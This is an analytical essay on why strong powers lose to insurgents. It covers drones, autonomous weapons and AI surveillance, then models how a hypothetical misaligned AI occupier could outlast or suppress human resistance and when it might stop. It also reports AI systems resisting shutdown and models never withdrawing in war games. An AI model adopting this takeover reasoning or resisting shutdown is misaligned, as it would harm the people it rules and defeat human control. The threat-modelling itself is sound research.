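Byman attributes the victories partly to repression on a scale that democracies rarely attempt. The Soviet Union deported roughly a tenth of the Baltic population during and after the Second World War, which cut the guerrillas off from food and supplies. Autocracies also have large security services that already watch their citizens. In the 1990s, Algeria's security services infiltrated rebel groups and pushed them towards extremism. When autocrats make concessions, they usually try to win over a useful elite and give the rebels' supporters little. In the same decade, Egypt's government gave the religious establishment more influence in return for its help against jihadists.

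The same methods of control weaken their armies. Autocrats often cannot trust their conscripts to fight insurgents, so they can use only part of their forces. Many choose officers for loyalty, and subordinates in a closed system are slow to report that a policy is failing. Corrupt officials let weapons through to the rebels. Even a victory may last only as long as the repression, because the population remains hostile.

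Autocrats also work hard to keep the support of their own people. Byman compares Russia's two wars in Chechnya. In the first, from 1994 to 1996, independent television showed the violence and the army's failings, and opposition grew. In the second, which began in 1999, the government censored the coverage and faced less discontent. Censorship probably helped, but many Russians also saw the second war as a response to a direct threat, because bombings of apartment blocks had killed almost 300 people in Russia shortly before it began. The government would not have needed to censor the news if it had been indifferent to public opinion.

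### Syria, Myanmar and Russia

Byman's first example of an autocrat who had survived against expectations was Bashar al-Assad, the president of Syria. Assad's forces had recovered most main cities by 2020. Rebels attacked from the north-west on 27 November 2024. On 8 December they took Damascus, and Assad fled to Moscow. Much of the army had stopped fighting. Assad had ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers only days before, too late to change their minds.

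Assad had everything at stake in this war and no home country to withdraw to, but many of his soldiers could take off their uniforms and go home. A theory of resolve that treats a government as a single person leaves out this difference. But Assad had also lost much of his foreign help. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. RAND found that inconsistent outside support for either side generally comes before that side's defeat. Assad's soldiers may have given up partly because they saw that nobody was coming to rescue them.

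Myanmar's army, which seized power in February 2021, has survived similar refusals. After several ethnic armed groups attacked together in October 2023, whole garrisons surrendered, including more than 2,000 soldiers in the town of Laukkai. The junta began conscription in 2024, and many young people fled abroad to avoid it. But the army recovered some towns in 2025, while China pressed some of the army's opponents to accept ceasefires. A party allied with the army then won the junta's elections in December 2025 and January 2026, which excluded the main opposition. An autocrat can lose a great deal of territory through refusals and still remain in power, at least while the senior officers stay together.

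Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how many casualties an autocracy can sometimes bear, although it is a war between states and so offers no evidence about who wins counterinsurgencies. By mid-2025 Western estimates put the number of Russians killed or wounded at about a million, and journalists had confirmed more than 100,000 deaths by name. The confirmed deaths alone are at least six times the Soviet death toll in Afghanistan, in a third of the time and from a country with half the population. Both governments were autocratic, so regime type cannot explain the difference. Russia's leaders probably saw much more at stake in Ukraine than Soviet leaders had in Afghanistan.

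Even so, the Russian government has tried to limit how many people it forces to fight. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. It then recruited mainly by offering volunteers large payments, often more than a year's average wage. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that had done some of the heaviest fighting, mutinied and sent a column towards Moscow. The mutiny ended within a day or so, but few Russian units tried to stop it.

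### Why the regime comparisons never test the absence of an audience

All these governments depended on people who could refuse to fight, desert or seize power. The statistical studies therefore compare governments that answer to voters with governments that answer mainly to soldiers, officers and party leaders. They can show whether answering to one group is a greater handicap than answering to the other, but not what would happen if a government answered to no one.

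Suppose that having a domestic audience of either kind raises a power's chance of losing from 20% to 50%. Democracies and autocracies would each lose half their wars. A researcher would correctly report that regime type makes no difference, even though more than half of the defeats would not have happened without an audience. Adding more wars to the data would not reveal the audience's effect, because every government in them would still have an audience.

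Researchers can compare autocrats who depend on many people with those who depend on few. Stalin may have come closest to depending on no one, since he had killed or imprisoned most of the officers and party members who might have opposed him. His forces defeated the insurgents in the Baltic states and western Ukraine. This hints that insurgents may find it harder to outlast a ruler who depends on fewer people, but the Soviet Union had also annexed these territories and was determined to keep them.

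Getmansky compared governments more systematically, by how many supporters their leaders needed, and found that this had no reliable effect on whether the governments won. But little can be learned from her data about a ruler who needs nobody, since even Stalin needed soldiers to carry out the deportations and railway workers to run the trains.

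## What changed when machines took over soldiers' risks

Both democracies and autocracies have had to find people willing to risk their lives fighting insurgents. Armed drones reduced that need. A drone's crew flies it from the ground, sometimes from thousands of kilometres away, so they are not hurt if insurgents shoot it down. Since 2001 the United States has used drones against armed groups in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere. These campaigns are the nearest real-world evidence of what happens when a strong power risks few of its own people.

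### Why cheaper wars may be harder to settle

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that replacing soldiers with machines will make wars more frequent but less decisive. Leaders need less political support for a war that kills few of their own people, so they will start more of them. These wars will be less decisive because many wars end once both sides have learned how much the other is willing to suffer, and fighting with machines reveals less about this. A government that keeps fighting while its soldiers die shows that it cares about the result, but one that loses only machines may care a lot or very little.

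The model in which a power quits when its losses reach a limit helps to explain this, again with invented numbers.

| War | Most the power will pay | Cost per year | Years until it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important war, fought with soldiers | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Important war, fought with machines | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Minor war, fought with machines | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If the power had to send soldiers, it would have given up the minor war after six months, so it would probably have stayed out. Machines let it fight both wars. The insurgents see the same drones in each and can't tell whether they need to hold out for five years or fifty, so they have a reason to keep fighting and find out. Gartzke expects such one-sided wars to last longer. Each war in the example does, but the average length may not rise much, because powers with machines also enter wars they care little about.

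Gartzke also expects more of the violence to fall on civilians. Insurgents who can find no soldiers to kill must either give in or attack someone else, such as the power's leaders, allies or citizens. The power has a similar problem, because an enemy that has lost its weapons can still refuse to submit. Before the Second World War, Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid the losses of trench warfare, and they meant to hit military targets. But their crews could seldom hit those targets, and both countries ended up bombing cities.

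Insurgents may hope that a power careful with its own people's lives will give up after a few deaths, as the United States did in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. But killing a power's civilians can also convince it that more is at stake. The September 11 attacks led the United States to invade Afghanistan.

In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh found some evidence that drone strikes that killed militants in Pakistan increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities. They think the drones drove militants into cities, where the government was stronger and civilians were easier to attack. A campaign that put no American pilots in danger therefore increased the danger to Pakistani city-dwellers.

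### Whether drones make the public readier to use force

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, showed Americans an invented news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Some read that drones would carry out the attack, others piloted aircraft, and others paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, those who read about paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving the plan the strongest support than those who read about drones, after adjusting for age, party and other characteristics. If 40% strongly supported the drone attack, about 32% would strongly support the paratrooper attack. The difference was slightly larger in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online.

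However, drones were no more popular than piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke point out that American pilots had faced little danger in recent wars, so taking them out of the aircraft made little difference to the public. Air power had already brought most of the political benefit that people expect from drones.

The effect looks small in Europe too. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, adapted the experiment for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Average support on a seven-point scale was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Telling respondents that drones put no soldiers at risk raised support for drones only to 4.06.

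Even this small effect may come from what people infer about the mission from the choice of weapon, such as how dangerous it is, rather than from the soldiers' safety. To test this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told people that the weather had decided whether the government used drones or ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two.

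In surveys and experiments, civilian deaths affected public support for strikes more than the use of drones did. In the European surveys, support fell by more than one point when people were reminded that drone strikes have often killed civilians, a drop over four times the gain from using drones. In an American experiment, *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) found that expected civilian casualties affected support for a strike more than its effectiveness or the type of weapon did. Civilian deaths in a real war may matter less to the public, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s, because many people never hear about them.

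These experiments suggest that a government gains only a little public support by replacing soldiers with drones. However, they test whether people would approve an attack, not whether they would tolerate a war that lasts for years. A government may gain more from not having to ask for support at all, since it doesn't need to call up reservists or justify soldiers' deaths to their families, but a survey cannot measure that.

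### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving each attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that such weapons could overcome drones' need for human operators and their vulnerability to signal jamming. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) adds that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian leaders would find it harder to learn what had happened there. Autonomous weapons could therefore weaken both of the restraints Merom describes, since the power using them would lose fewer soldiers and its critics at home would hear less about brutality.

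RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses a formal model of two major powers in conflict over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering its economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. In the project's survey, robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

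Research on public attitudes to weapon autonomy itself is mixed. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was highest in China, but people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

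Autonomy may also change who gets blamed for mistakes. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three American experiments in which people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths when the drone had more autonomy. If the blame moves to the leaders who deployed the weapon, they will still have a reason to be cautious, but if it disappears, they will have less to fear from killing civilians by mistake.

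### What drone strikes did to armed groups

The best evidence on whether drones weaken armed groups comes from Pakistan. Almost all the American strikes there hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region on the Afghan border. Al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban, sheltered in the region.

In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi used data from 2007 to 2011 and found that drone strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks. Nearby areas also became slightly safer, so militants did not seem to be moving their attacks there. But the study found no clear effect beyond the week of the strike. In an early draft quoted by The American Prospect, Johnston and Sarbahi thought drones were more likely to disrupt militants' operations than to defeat al-Qaeda.

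In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore studied the whole American drone programme instead of single strikes, comparing areas where the drones could fly with areas where they could not. They found 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month and 51 to 86 fewer casualties where drones could fly. The damage from the strikes could not account for the whole drop. Militants who feared the drones also travelled less, avoided communicating and stopped trusting one another.

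*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) seems to contradict these results. Rigterink compared strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed, reasoning that chance largely decides which ones succeed. The data cover 137 strikes aimed at individual leaders, according to Political Science Now. Groups carried out more attacks after a leader's death than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%. Rigterink's main explanation is that new leaders had less control over members who favored more violence than the leadership did.

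The findings can all be true. Suppose a group carries out 20 attacks a month without drones overhead and 10 with them. If a strike then kills its leader, attacks rise to 15. Mir and Moore would find that drones reduce violence, and Rigterink would find that killing a leader increases it by half. Rigterink also counted each group's attacks everywhere, while the other two studies covered mainly the tribal areas and would have missed attacks that moved to distant cities.

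Many critics also argue that drones create more militants than they kill. Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, found little or no sign of this in interviews and surveys in Pakistan. Evidence from other countries is thinner. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Exploring a Link Between Drone Strikes and Retaliation* mentions a journalist's argument that strikes in Yemen strengthened al-Qaeda and undermined the government. It also describes a study of Afghanistan and Pakistan that found the effects differed between Taliban factions.

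### Striking and governing

None of these studies covers who ruled the tribal areas after the strikes. Britain had governed the region through local chiefs, and despite several large military operations it never subdued the population. Pakistan kept much the same system. American drones made life dangerous for the militants, but they did not collect taxes, settle disputes or protect villagers who informed on the Taliban. To take back North Waziristan in 2014, Pakistan sent in tens of thousands of soldiers.

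In Patricia Sullivan's terms, a drone can kill a commander by force alone, but governing requires millions of people to comply even when nobody is watching them. Drones came closest to changing everyday behaviour through the fear that Mir and Moore describe, but that fear led militants to hide rather than obey.

Gartzke thinks the large number of soldiers needed for occupation helped end European colonialism, and notes that heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control." But he expects cheap ground robots to take over patrols and other routine work, which could make occupation attractive again. He also warns that a government could use the same machines to repress its own people.

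No power has yet occupied a country this way. Besides patrolling, an occupier has to know whom to stop. Lyall and Wilson argued that soldiers in vehicles learned too little about the people around them. A robot might have the same weakness, or it might learn more than a foreign soldier could if it had good sensors and spoke the language well. In Pakistan, better information came partly from hiring people. According to War on the Rocks, targeting improved during Barack Obama's first term as the United States bought better drones, employed more analysts and linguists, and expanded its intelligence networks. Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, likewise attributes the campaign's success to the combination of drones, local partners and quick action.

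### Which limit decided the war in Afghanistan

The United States used drones in Afghanistan from 2001 until its last days there, and the Taliban still returned to power.

American casualties were low by the end of the war in Afghanistan, with no combat deaths between February 2020 and the Kabul airport bombing in August 2021. Machines were only part of the reason. Afghans were doing most of the fighting, and President Ashraf Ghani said in 2019 that more than 45,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died since he took office in 2014. The Taliban had also agreed in February 2020 not to attack the Americans while they withdrew. President Joe Biden expected attacks to resume if he kept troops there, so fear of casualties may still have influenced his decision to withdraw.

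The United States could also have afforded to continue the war for many more years. A Pentagon official put the cost at about $45 billion for 2018, roughly 0.2% of American GDP. But American leaders had other uses for the money and attention. When Biden announced the withdrawal in April 2021, he argued that the country needed to concentrate on other challenges, including competition with China. Mack's theory predicts that a strong power will put other priorities ahead of a war with low stakes, even when few of its soldiers are dying.

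Poor information limited what the strikes could achieve. On 29 August 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a drone missile. They believed the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State, but he worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, including the driver and seven children. The missile hit the car it was aimed at, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped.

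The weakness of the Afghan government was probably the main obstacle to winning. Its forces officially had about 300,000 members, far more than the Taliban, but many existed only on the payroll. American air power helped them retake cities such as Kunduz, which the Taliban briefly captured in 2015, but it could not make soldiers loyal to a government they considered corrupt, or replace that government with a better one. The contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying left with the Americans, and the Taliban took almost every provincial capital in under two weeks.

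The order of events makes it hard to separate the effects of the Afghan government's weakness from those of the American decision to leave. Afghan soldiers had less reason to fight once they knew their ally was leaving, and the United States might have delayed the defeat for years by staying. But after two decades the government still could not survive alone, so staying would have meant an open-ended commitment. Drones reduced the risk to American soldiers, but they did not bring that commitment any closer to an end.

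### The people behind the drones

Drone campaigns still needed many people, though few of them were in danger. Crews flew the aircraft, mechanics repaired them, and informants risked their lives to identify targets. In 2015 the US Air Force cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because overworked crews were leaving faster than it could train new ones. The campaign in Pakistan also began with the consent of the country's government, which withdrew that consent in 2013.

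Elected leaders chose to begin these campaigns, Congress paid for them, and journalists and courts could examine at least some of the results. The evidence therefore covers powers that had made their pilots safe but still answered to people at home, and it can't show how a power with no crews and no voters would behave. Low risk did not keep the American campaign in Pakistan going indefinitely. Strikes there peaked in 2010 and stopped in 2018, when al-Qaeda in the country was much weaker and Washington had other priorities.

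## What each explanation predicts for an AI occupier

The American drone campaigns protected their crews, but voters, Congress and allied governments could still end the campaigns. An AI occupier, meaning a misaligned AI system that rules a human population by force through machines that carry out its orders, would have no such people to answer to. It would also have no soldiers whose deaths it minded and would not grow weary, so the length of a war would not by itself make it less willing to continue. But it would have aims, and it couldn't use the machines and energy it commits to the war for anything else.

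A real AI system might also need human workers or face rivals, and either could give it reasons to stop. The hypothetical omits both to isolate the effect of removing the audience at home. No AI system has ruled people this way, so the predictions have to come from theories about human powers.

### Stakes and staying power

In the simple model of Mack's theory, the human power would accept total losses of 100 and lost 20 a year, so it left after five years. The insurgents could hold out for fifteen. Suppose four-fifths of the power's yearly losses came from soldiers' deaths and the political trouble they caused. An AI whose only losses were machines would then lose 4 a year.

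| Side | Most it will pay (V) | Cost per year (c) | Years until it quits (V/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human power | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| AI with the same stake | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| AI whose survival is at stake | 1,000 | 4 | 250 |
| Insurgents | 900 | 60 | 15 |

With the same stake as the human power, the AI lasts 25 years and the insurgents give up first. Any yearly losses below about 6.7 would reverse the original result. But an AI that never tires may still not care much about a territory. If it would accept total losses of only 50, it would leave after 12.5 years and the insurgents would win.

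The model may also be wrong about how such a system would decide. In the model, losses build up until a side has had enough, which is a reasonable description of a public. A system without weariness might ignore past losses and decide each year whether the territory is worth the next year's cost. If holding it is worth 5 a year and costs 4, the AI stays indefinitely. If the cost rises to 6 and looks likely to remain there, the AI leaves at once. The insurgents gain nothing just by lasting in either case. Henry Kissinger's remark about Vietnam, quoted by Mack, that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose" holds only if the other side eventually runs out of patience.

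An AI might also escape a dilemma that Mack took from Mao. If an occupier spreads its forces out to control territory, each unit is vulnerable, but if it concentrates them, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending many more troops can solve the problem but increases opposition at home. An AI that could build more machines would face only the material cost.

The predictions so far apply to an AI that could lose the war and carry on elsewhere, as France did after Algeria. An AI would have much more at stake if people could shut it down once they regained control. Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that researchers have already observed AI systems resisting shutdown. Such an AI would resemble a settler government more than a distant empire. Mack thought the question for settler governments was how to fight the insurgents, not whether to. But settlers could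 give up power and live, so an AI that expected people to delete it would have even less reason to give in than they did.

The insurgents' willingness to suffer could change too. Mack thought it depended heavily on how certain they were of eventually winning. He points out that in Nazi-occupied Europe, most people preferred surrender to resistance until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the early resistance, because for them surrender meant death. If people believed that an AI could never tire, many might not fight at all. In the model, halving the insurgents' limit to 450 makes them quit after seven and a half years. But an AI that threatened everyone's life would leave people with little to gain by surrendering.

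*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers a little evidence on how AI systems behave when a conflict goes badly. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with options ranging from complete surrender to nuclear war. Over more than 300 turns, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

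This is weak evidence about an occupation. The models were playing human leaders, lost nothing real, and faced a short crisis instead of years of guerrilla war. Their behaviour also depended on the situation. One model was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. Resolve may therefore differ between AIs, and the same AI may be more resolved in one war than in another.

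### An occupier that nothing restrains from brutality

Merom's theory predicts a larger change, because an AI has no citizens to object to losses or brutality. Insurgents have counted on such opposition. Mack quotes E. L. Katzenbach's summary of Mao's belief that "countries with legislative bodies simply cannot take a war of attrition". But the freedom to be brutal helps an occupier only if brutality works, and the village studies of Chechnya and Vietnam found opposite effects.

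Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that government violence increases rebellion until it reaches a threshold, beyond which the rebels can no longer replace their losses. He assumes that civilians mostly want to survive and will support whichever side is more dangerous to oppose. If a government has poor information, much of its violence hits the wrong people, so it has to use a great deal of violence to become the more dangerous side to oppose.

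Zhukov tested this on monthly data from Chechnya's 14 districts between 2000 and 2012. For a district with no government operations in a given month, his main model predicts less than one rebel attack the next month. With 100 operations it predicts 18 attacks, and with 250 it again predicts less than one. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the 71 countries he examined, though the share ranged from 60% to 96% depending on the data and the method.

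We have the least evidence about the extreme levels of violence that matter most for an AI. The average Chechen district had 17 government operations a month, so very few had 250. In Zhukov's alternative model, the peak is 297 rebel attacks a month, but no district in the data had more than 64. Attacks may also have fallen after the most violent months partly because fighting rarely stays that heavy for long.

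If Zhukov is right, an AI would be more likely than a human government to pass the threshold. He lists norms, treaties and ammunition shortages among the limits that keep governments below it, and only the shortages would clearly apply to an AI. He also argues that a government has to keep up its repression, because challengers return once it relaxes. Violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet repression. An AI would have no reforming successor and would not grow tired of repression, so it might never relax.

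But his theory requires that people be safer if they cooperate. If an AI killed so indiscriminately that obedience protected nobody, people would have no reason to obey. So removing Merom's restraints would make extreme violence more likely, but would help the AI control people only if obeying still protected them.

### Why the null result does not carry over

Democracies and autocracies lose to insurgents about equally often, but both have audiences of some kind. Their similar records therefore don't show that audiences make little difference, or that an AI without one would do no better than the Soviet Union or the United States.

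Because every government in the studies had an audience, very different theories fit the finding equally well, as these invented figures for how often each kind of occupier loses show:

| Effect of an audience | Democracy | Autocracy | AI with no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a power give up | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| It makes no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It corrects a power's mistakes | 50% | 50% | 70% |

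The studies can test only the first two columns of figures, which are identical in every row. The last row is plausible, since people who can complain about a failing policy may force a government to change it. An AI that killed or ignored everyone who might contradict it could keep making the same mistake.

The finding may also reflect a mix of advantages and disadvantages of autocracy that an AI would not share. An autocrat can censor bad news but has to guard against a coup. According to War on the Rocks, authoritarian governments therefore keep their armies weak or politicised, and Bashar al-Assad had four intelligence agencies watching his army. If autocracies win as often as democracies despite this weakness, a ruler that could rely completely on its forces might win more often than either.

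The null result therefore does not predict how an AI would do, in either direction.

### Obstacles that remain without an audience

Other explanations depend less on the occupier's resolve. Opposite strategies would still matter, but less. Guerrillas who avoid battle win largely by prolonging the war, which would not hurt an AI with no public expecting a quick victory. The AI would still have to find them, so it might fail to end the war even if it never lost.

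Patricia Sullivan describes the difficulty of making people comply. How much an AI occupier would face this difficulty would depend on what it wanted. If it wanted people to work, pay taxes or obey its laws, it would need their compliance as much as a human occupier does, and its patience would help only if they eventually gave in.

The identification problem does not depend on resolve either. An AI that never tired could still arrest the wrong people, and its mistakes could create new insurgents. But AI might plausibly provide better information.

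### Whether AI surveillance would solve the identification problem

Meserole (2018), in *Wars of None*, suggested that enough cameras, sensors and facial recognition might let a government do without informants and "bypass civilians altogether". He also considered a future in which cheap AI weapons strengthen insurgents. He expected surveillance to leave insurgents less room in most countries, but thought the technology might make them stronger in weak states.

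General William Westmoreland made a similar prediction during the Vietnam War, saying that armies would have their enemies "located, tracked and targeted almost instantaneously" (quoted in Zweibelson 2023, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*). Computers and sensors had improved enormously by 2021, but the Taliban still won in Afghanistan that year.

AI has made it much easier to work out which pseudonymous online profiles belong to the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the best result, language models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

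Suppose an AI occupier could find insurgents equally well. Among 1,000 insurgents and 99,000 civilians, it would catch 680 insurgents and wrongly arrest about 76 civilians. The well-informed army in the earlier example caught 800 insurgents but arrested 990 civilians. The AI would do better mainly because it would wrongly accuse fewer than 0.1% of civilians, compared with the army's 1%. Because insurgents are rare, even a system that caught 95% of them would hold more civilians than insurgents if it wrongly accused 1% of civilians.

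But matching profiles is much easier than identifying insurgents. The people in the study had written a lot online, and the researchers knew the correct matches. An insurgent may write nothing, and an occupier often can't check whether a suspect helped the insurgents. Some people help only once, or under threat.

### What Gaza, Mali and Xinjiang suggest

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known recent case of AI in counterinsurgency. War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025) describes the Lavender and Gospel systems, which combined phone records, social networks and intercepted messages to propose targets. Israel carried out 15,000 strikes in the first 35 days. Israeli officials insist people reviewed the targets, but whistleblowers said some approvals took as little as 20 seconds. The software could also repeat human errors, such as treating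 any man of military age as a militant, on a large scale.

More than 67,000 Palestinians had died by October 2025, but that total doesn't measure how accurately the software identified fighters. The rules reportedly allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so many civilians would have died even if the software had identified every target correctly. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI sped up the bombing and made it look like "thousands of legally defensible decisions". A human government may value that appearance because it has critics to answer, but an AI occupier would not need it.

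Good sensors did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that began the war in Gaza. Cohen (2026) recounts in *How Israel's War in Gaza (Partially) Rehabilitated Counterinsurgency Theory* that Israel had a billion-dollar border wall, remote cameras and signals intelligence, and had intercepted Hamas's battle plan a year earlier. Israel had the information but misjudged what Hamas would do. An AI might interpret such a plan better, or it might make the same mistake if it expected its opponents to be too weak to attack.

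Israel then killed an estimated 20,000 or more Hamas fighters. Hamas had started with more than 30,000 and recruited others during the war, and in February 2026 it was still the dominant force in the half of Gaza that Israeli troops did not occupy. Cohen attributes this largely to Israel's reluctance to hold the ground it had cleared and set up another government there. Gaza suggests that finding and killing fighters is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that an AI occupier would fail, because an AI with enough machines could hold ground for much longer.

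In Mali, a military government and its Russian allies have fought jihadists with drones and other sensors but few willing informants. Small Wars Journal's *The Eyes See, the Hands Do* (2026) reports that they failed to anticipate a fuel blockade of the capital, which must have required long preparation and large movements of fighters and supplies. Between January and October 2024, Malian and Russian forces killed about 1,063 civilians in 255 operations. Fear of these forces discouraged people from informing, so the forces had to rely even more on sensors.

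The article claims that the Russian-backed forces have not slowed insurgent attacks, but its own figures show a fall from 326 attacks in 2023 to 279 in 2024. It is more convincing on what sensors miss. Some village leaders in central Mali negotiated local truces with the insurgents, and an aerial camera would have shown only that insurgents were present. A system that could follow every conversation might understand these negotiations, but it would need microphones or phones where people were talking. Mali's forces had much less surveillance than that, so we can learn little from their failure about an AI that could watch and listen everywhere.

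China's surveillance in Xinjiang is closer to that. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a platform that reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks people for signs of supposed instability. The authorities sometimes act on probabilistic results. The Chinese government reported that terrorist attacks stopped, but it also detained hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million. Because it was willing to detain so many people who were not insurgents, it did not need to identify insurgents accurately. The case supports the idea that a strong state can prevent an insurgency through surveillance and mass detention, but not that surveillance alone would prevent one.

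Surveillance may also work without identifying anyone correctly. In *Self-Determination in the Age of Algorithmic Warfare*, Lahmann (2025) argues that constant monitoring of Palestinians for "anomalous behaviour" prevents spontaneous collective political action. People who think a machine will notice every unusual meeting may stop meeting. An AI occupier could then prevent an organised insurgency from forming, even if it often misjudged individuals.

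Zhukov's data fit this view. He writes that "violence is a substitute for information", and he found that governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold with much less violence than others. He also estimates that, after civil wars, more than 75% of governments that created new secret police agencies lasted fifty years, compared with 47% of those that did not. These are correlations, and governments with strong police may be more capable in other ways.

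AI surveillance would probably make insurgency much harder wherever the occupier controls the ground, cameras cover the streets and people depend on phones. It is much less certain that surveillance could also predict who would turn against the occupier next.

### If the AI wants territory and not obedience

Most occupiers have wanted something from the people they ruled. Zhukov's theory assumes that governments and rebels both need civilians for taxes, labour, supplies and intelligence, so civilians can hurt a government by refusing to cooperate. An AI that wanted only land, minerals or energy might not need any of that from civilians.

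It could then achieve its aim by force alone, removing people from an area and keeping them out, as governments have done when deporting whole communities. The identification problem would also shrink, because an occupier that treats everyone inside a boundary as an intruder does not have to tell insurgents from civilians. Insurgents might still damage its installations and force it to use more resources, but they could not defeat it by persuading others to disobey.

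The historical record is a poor guide to an AI occupier that is indifferent to whether people live. Insurgents survived against human powers partly because those powers wanted living subjects, or at least could not bring themselves to kill or expel everyone. Such an AI would have neither reason to hold back.

An AI that did want obedience would have new ways to seek it. Zweibelson describes how the Taliban spent years persuading Afghan soldiers and police not to resist, by phone, by text message and in person. An AI could hold such conversations with millions of people at once. If they were persuaded, it would need less force, but people might distrust anything an occupier told them.

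### The predictions compared

The confidence ratings below are rough judgements about how far each explanation applies to an AI, given the evidence for it among human powers.

| Explanation | What the AI case removes | What remains | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest asymmetry | Soldiers' deaths, political costs and weariness | How much the AI has at stake | It outlasts most insurgents, especially if defeat means shutdown | Moderate |
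| Democratic weakness | Objections to losses and brutality | Whether brutality makes people submit | It uses more force, but gains control only if submission protects people | Low |
| Null result on regime type | Every audience, including an autocrat's officers | No comparable case | None in either direction | None |
| Opposite strategies | The need to win quickly | Opponents who avoid battle | Wars may drag on, but delay alone no longer defeats it | Moderate |
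| War aims | The need for compliance, if it wants only territory or resources | The need for compliance, if it wants obedience | It finds territory easier to hold than people to govern | Moderate |
| Identification problem | Much of the labour of watching people | Hidden loyalties and false accusations | It finds more insurgents but still makes mistakes | Low to moderate |

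## What could still make an AI occupier stop or bargain

An AI occupier could have reasons to stop even if it felt nothing. Human workers or rival powers, which the predictions so far leave out, could each give it one. The occupation would also take energy and chips that the AI could use for something else.

### What an occupation costs a machine

If an AI weighs a territory's value against the cost of holding it for another year, that cost includes what the garrison's machines could earn elsewhere. Suppose the territory is worth 5 a year and the garrison uses 2 in energy and repairs. If the machines could earn 2 elsewhere, the full cost is 4 and the AI stays. If it then finds a mine where they could earn 4, the full cost rises to 6 and it leaves, even though the insurgents are doing no more damage than before.

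Mack described the same competition for resources inside human governments, where ending a war can take years of political argument. An AI would have no earlier decision to defend, so it might abandon a bad occupation sooner than a human government. But if it could easily build extra machines for the mine, it would not need to take any from the garrison. Competing uses for resources restrain an occupier only when something it needs is scarce, such as energy, chips or factories.

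Machines also wear out. If a fifth of them fail each year and the AI can't replace them, about half remain after three years and a third after five. Insurgents who survived that long would gain by waiting, much as they do when an occupier's public tires of a war. An AI that controlled its own chip and robot factories would only have to spend resources on repairs and replacements. It might not have to build every machine itself. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot or internet-connected device, although slow responses and unreliable control still limit them.

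Robots can cost more than people. Toropov (2026) tested a two-armed robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, and each attempt at a task cost about $5. At that price, a robot that made a hundred attempts a day would use $500 of computing, more than most human guards earn in a day. But the cost of computing for a given task has usually fallen quickly, so this limit on an AI occupier may not last.

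The damage people can do also matters less as an AI grows, because the same damage is a smaller share of its output (Mohseni 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*). If resistance destroys 10 units a year, the AI loses a tenth of its output when it produces 100 units a year, but only a thousandth when it produces 10,000.

### Which work still needs people

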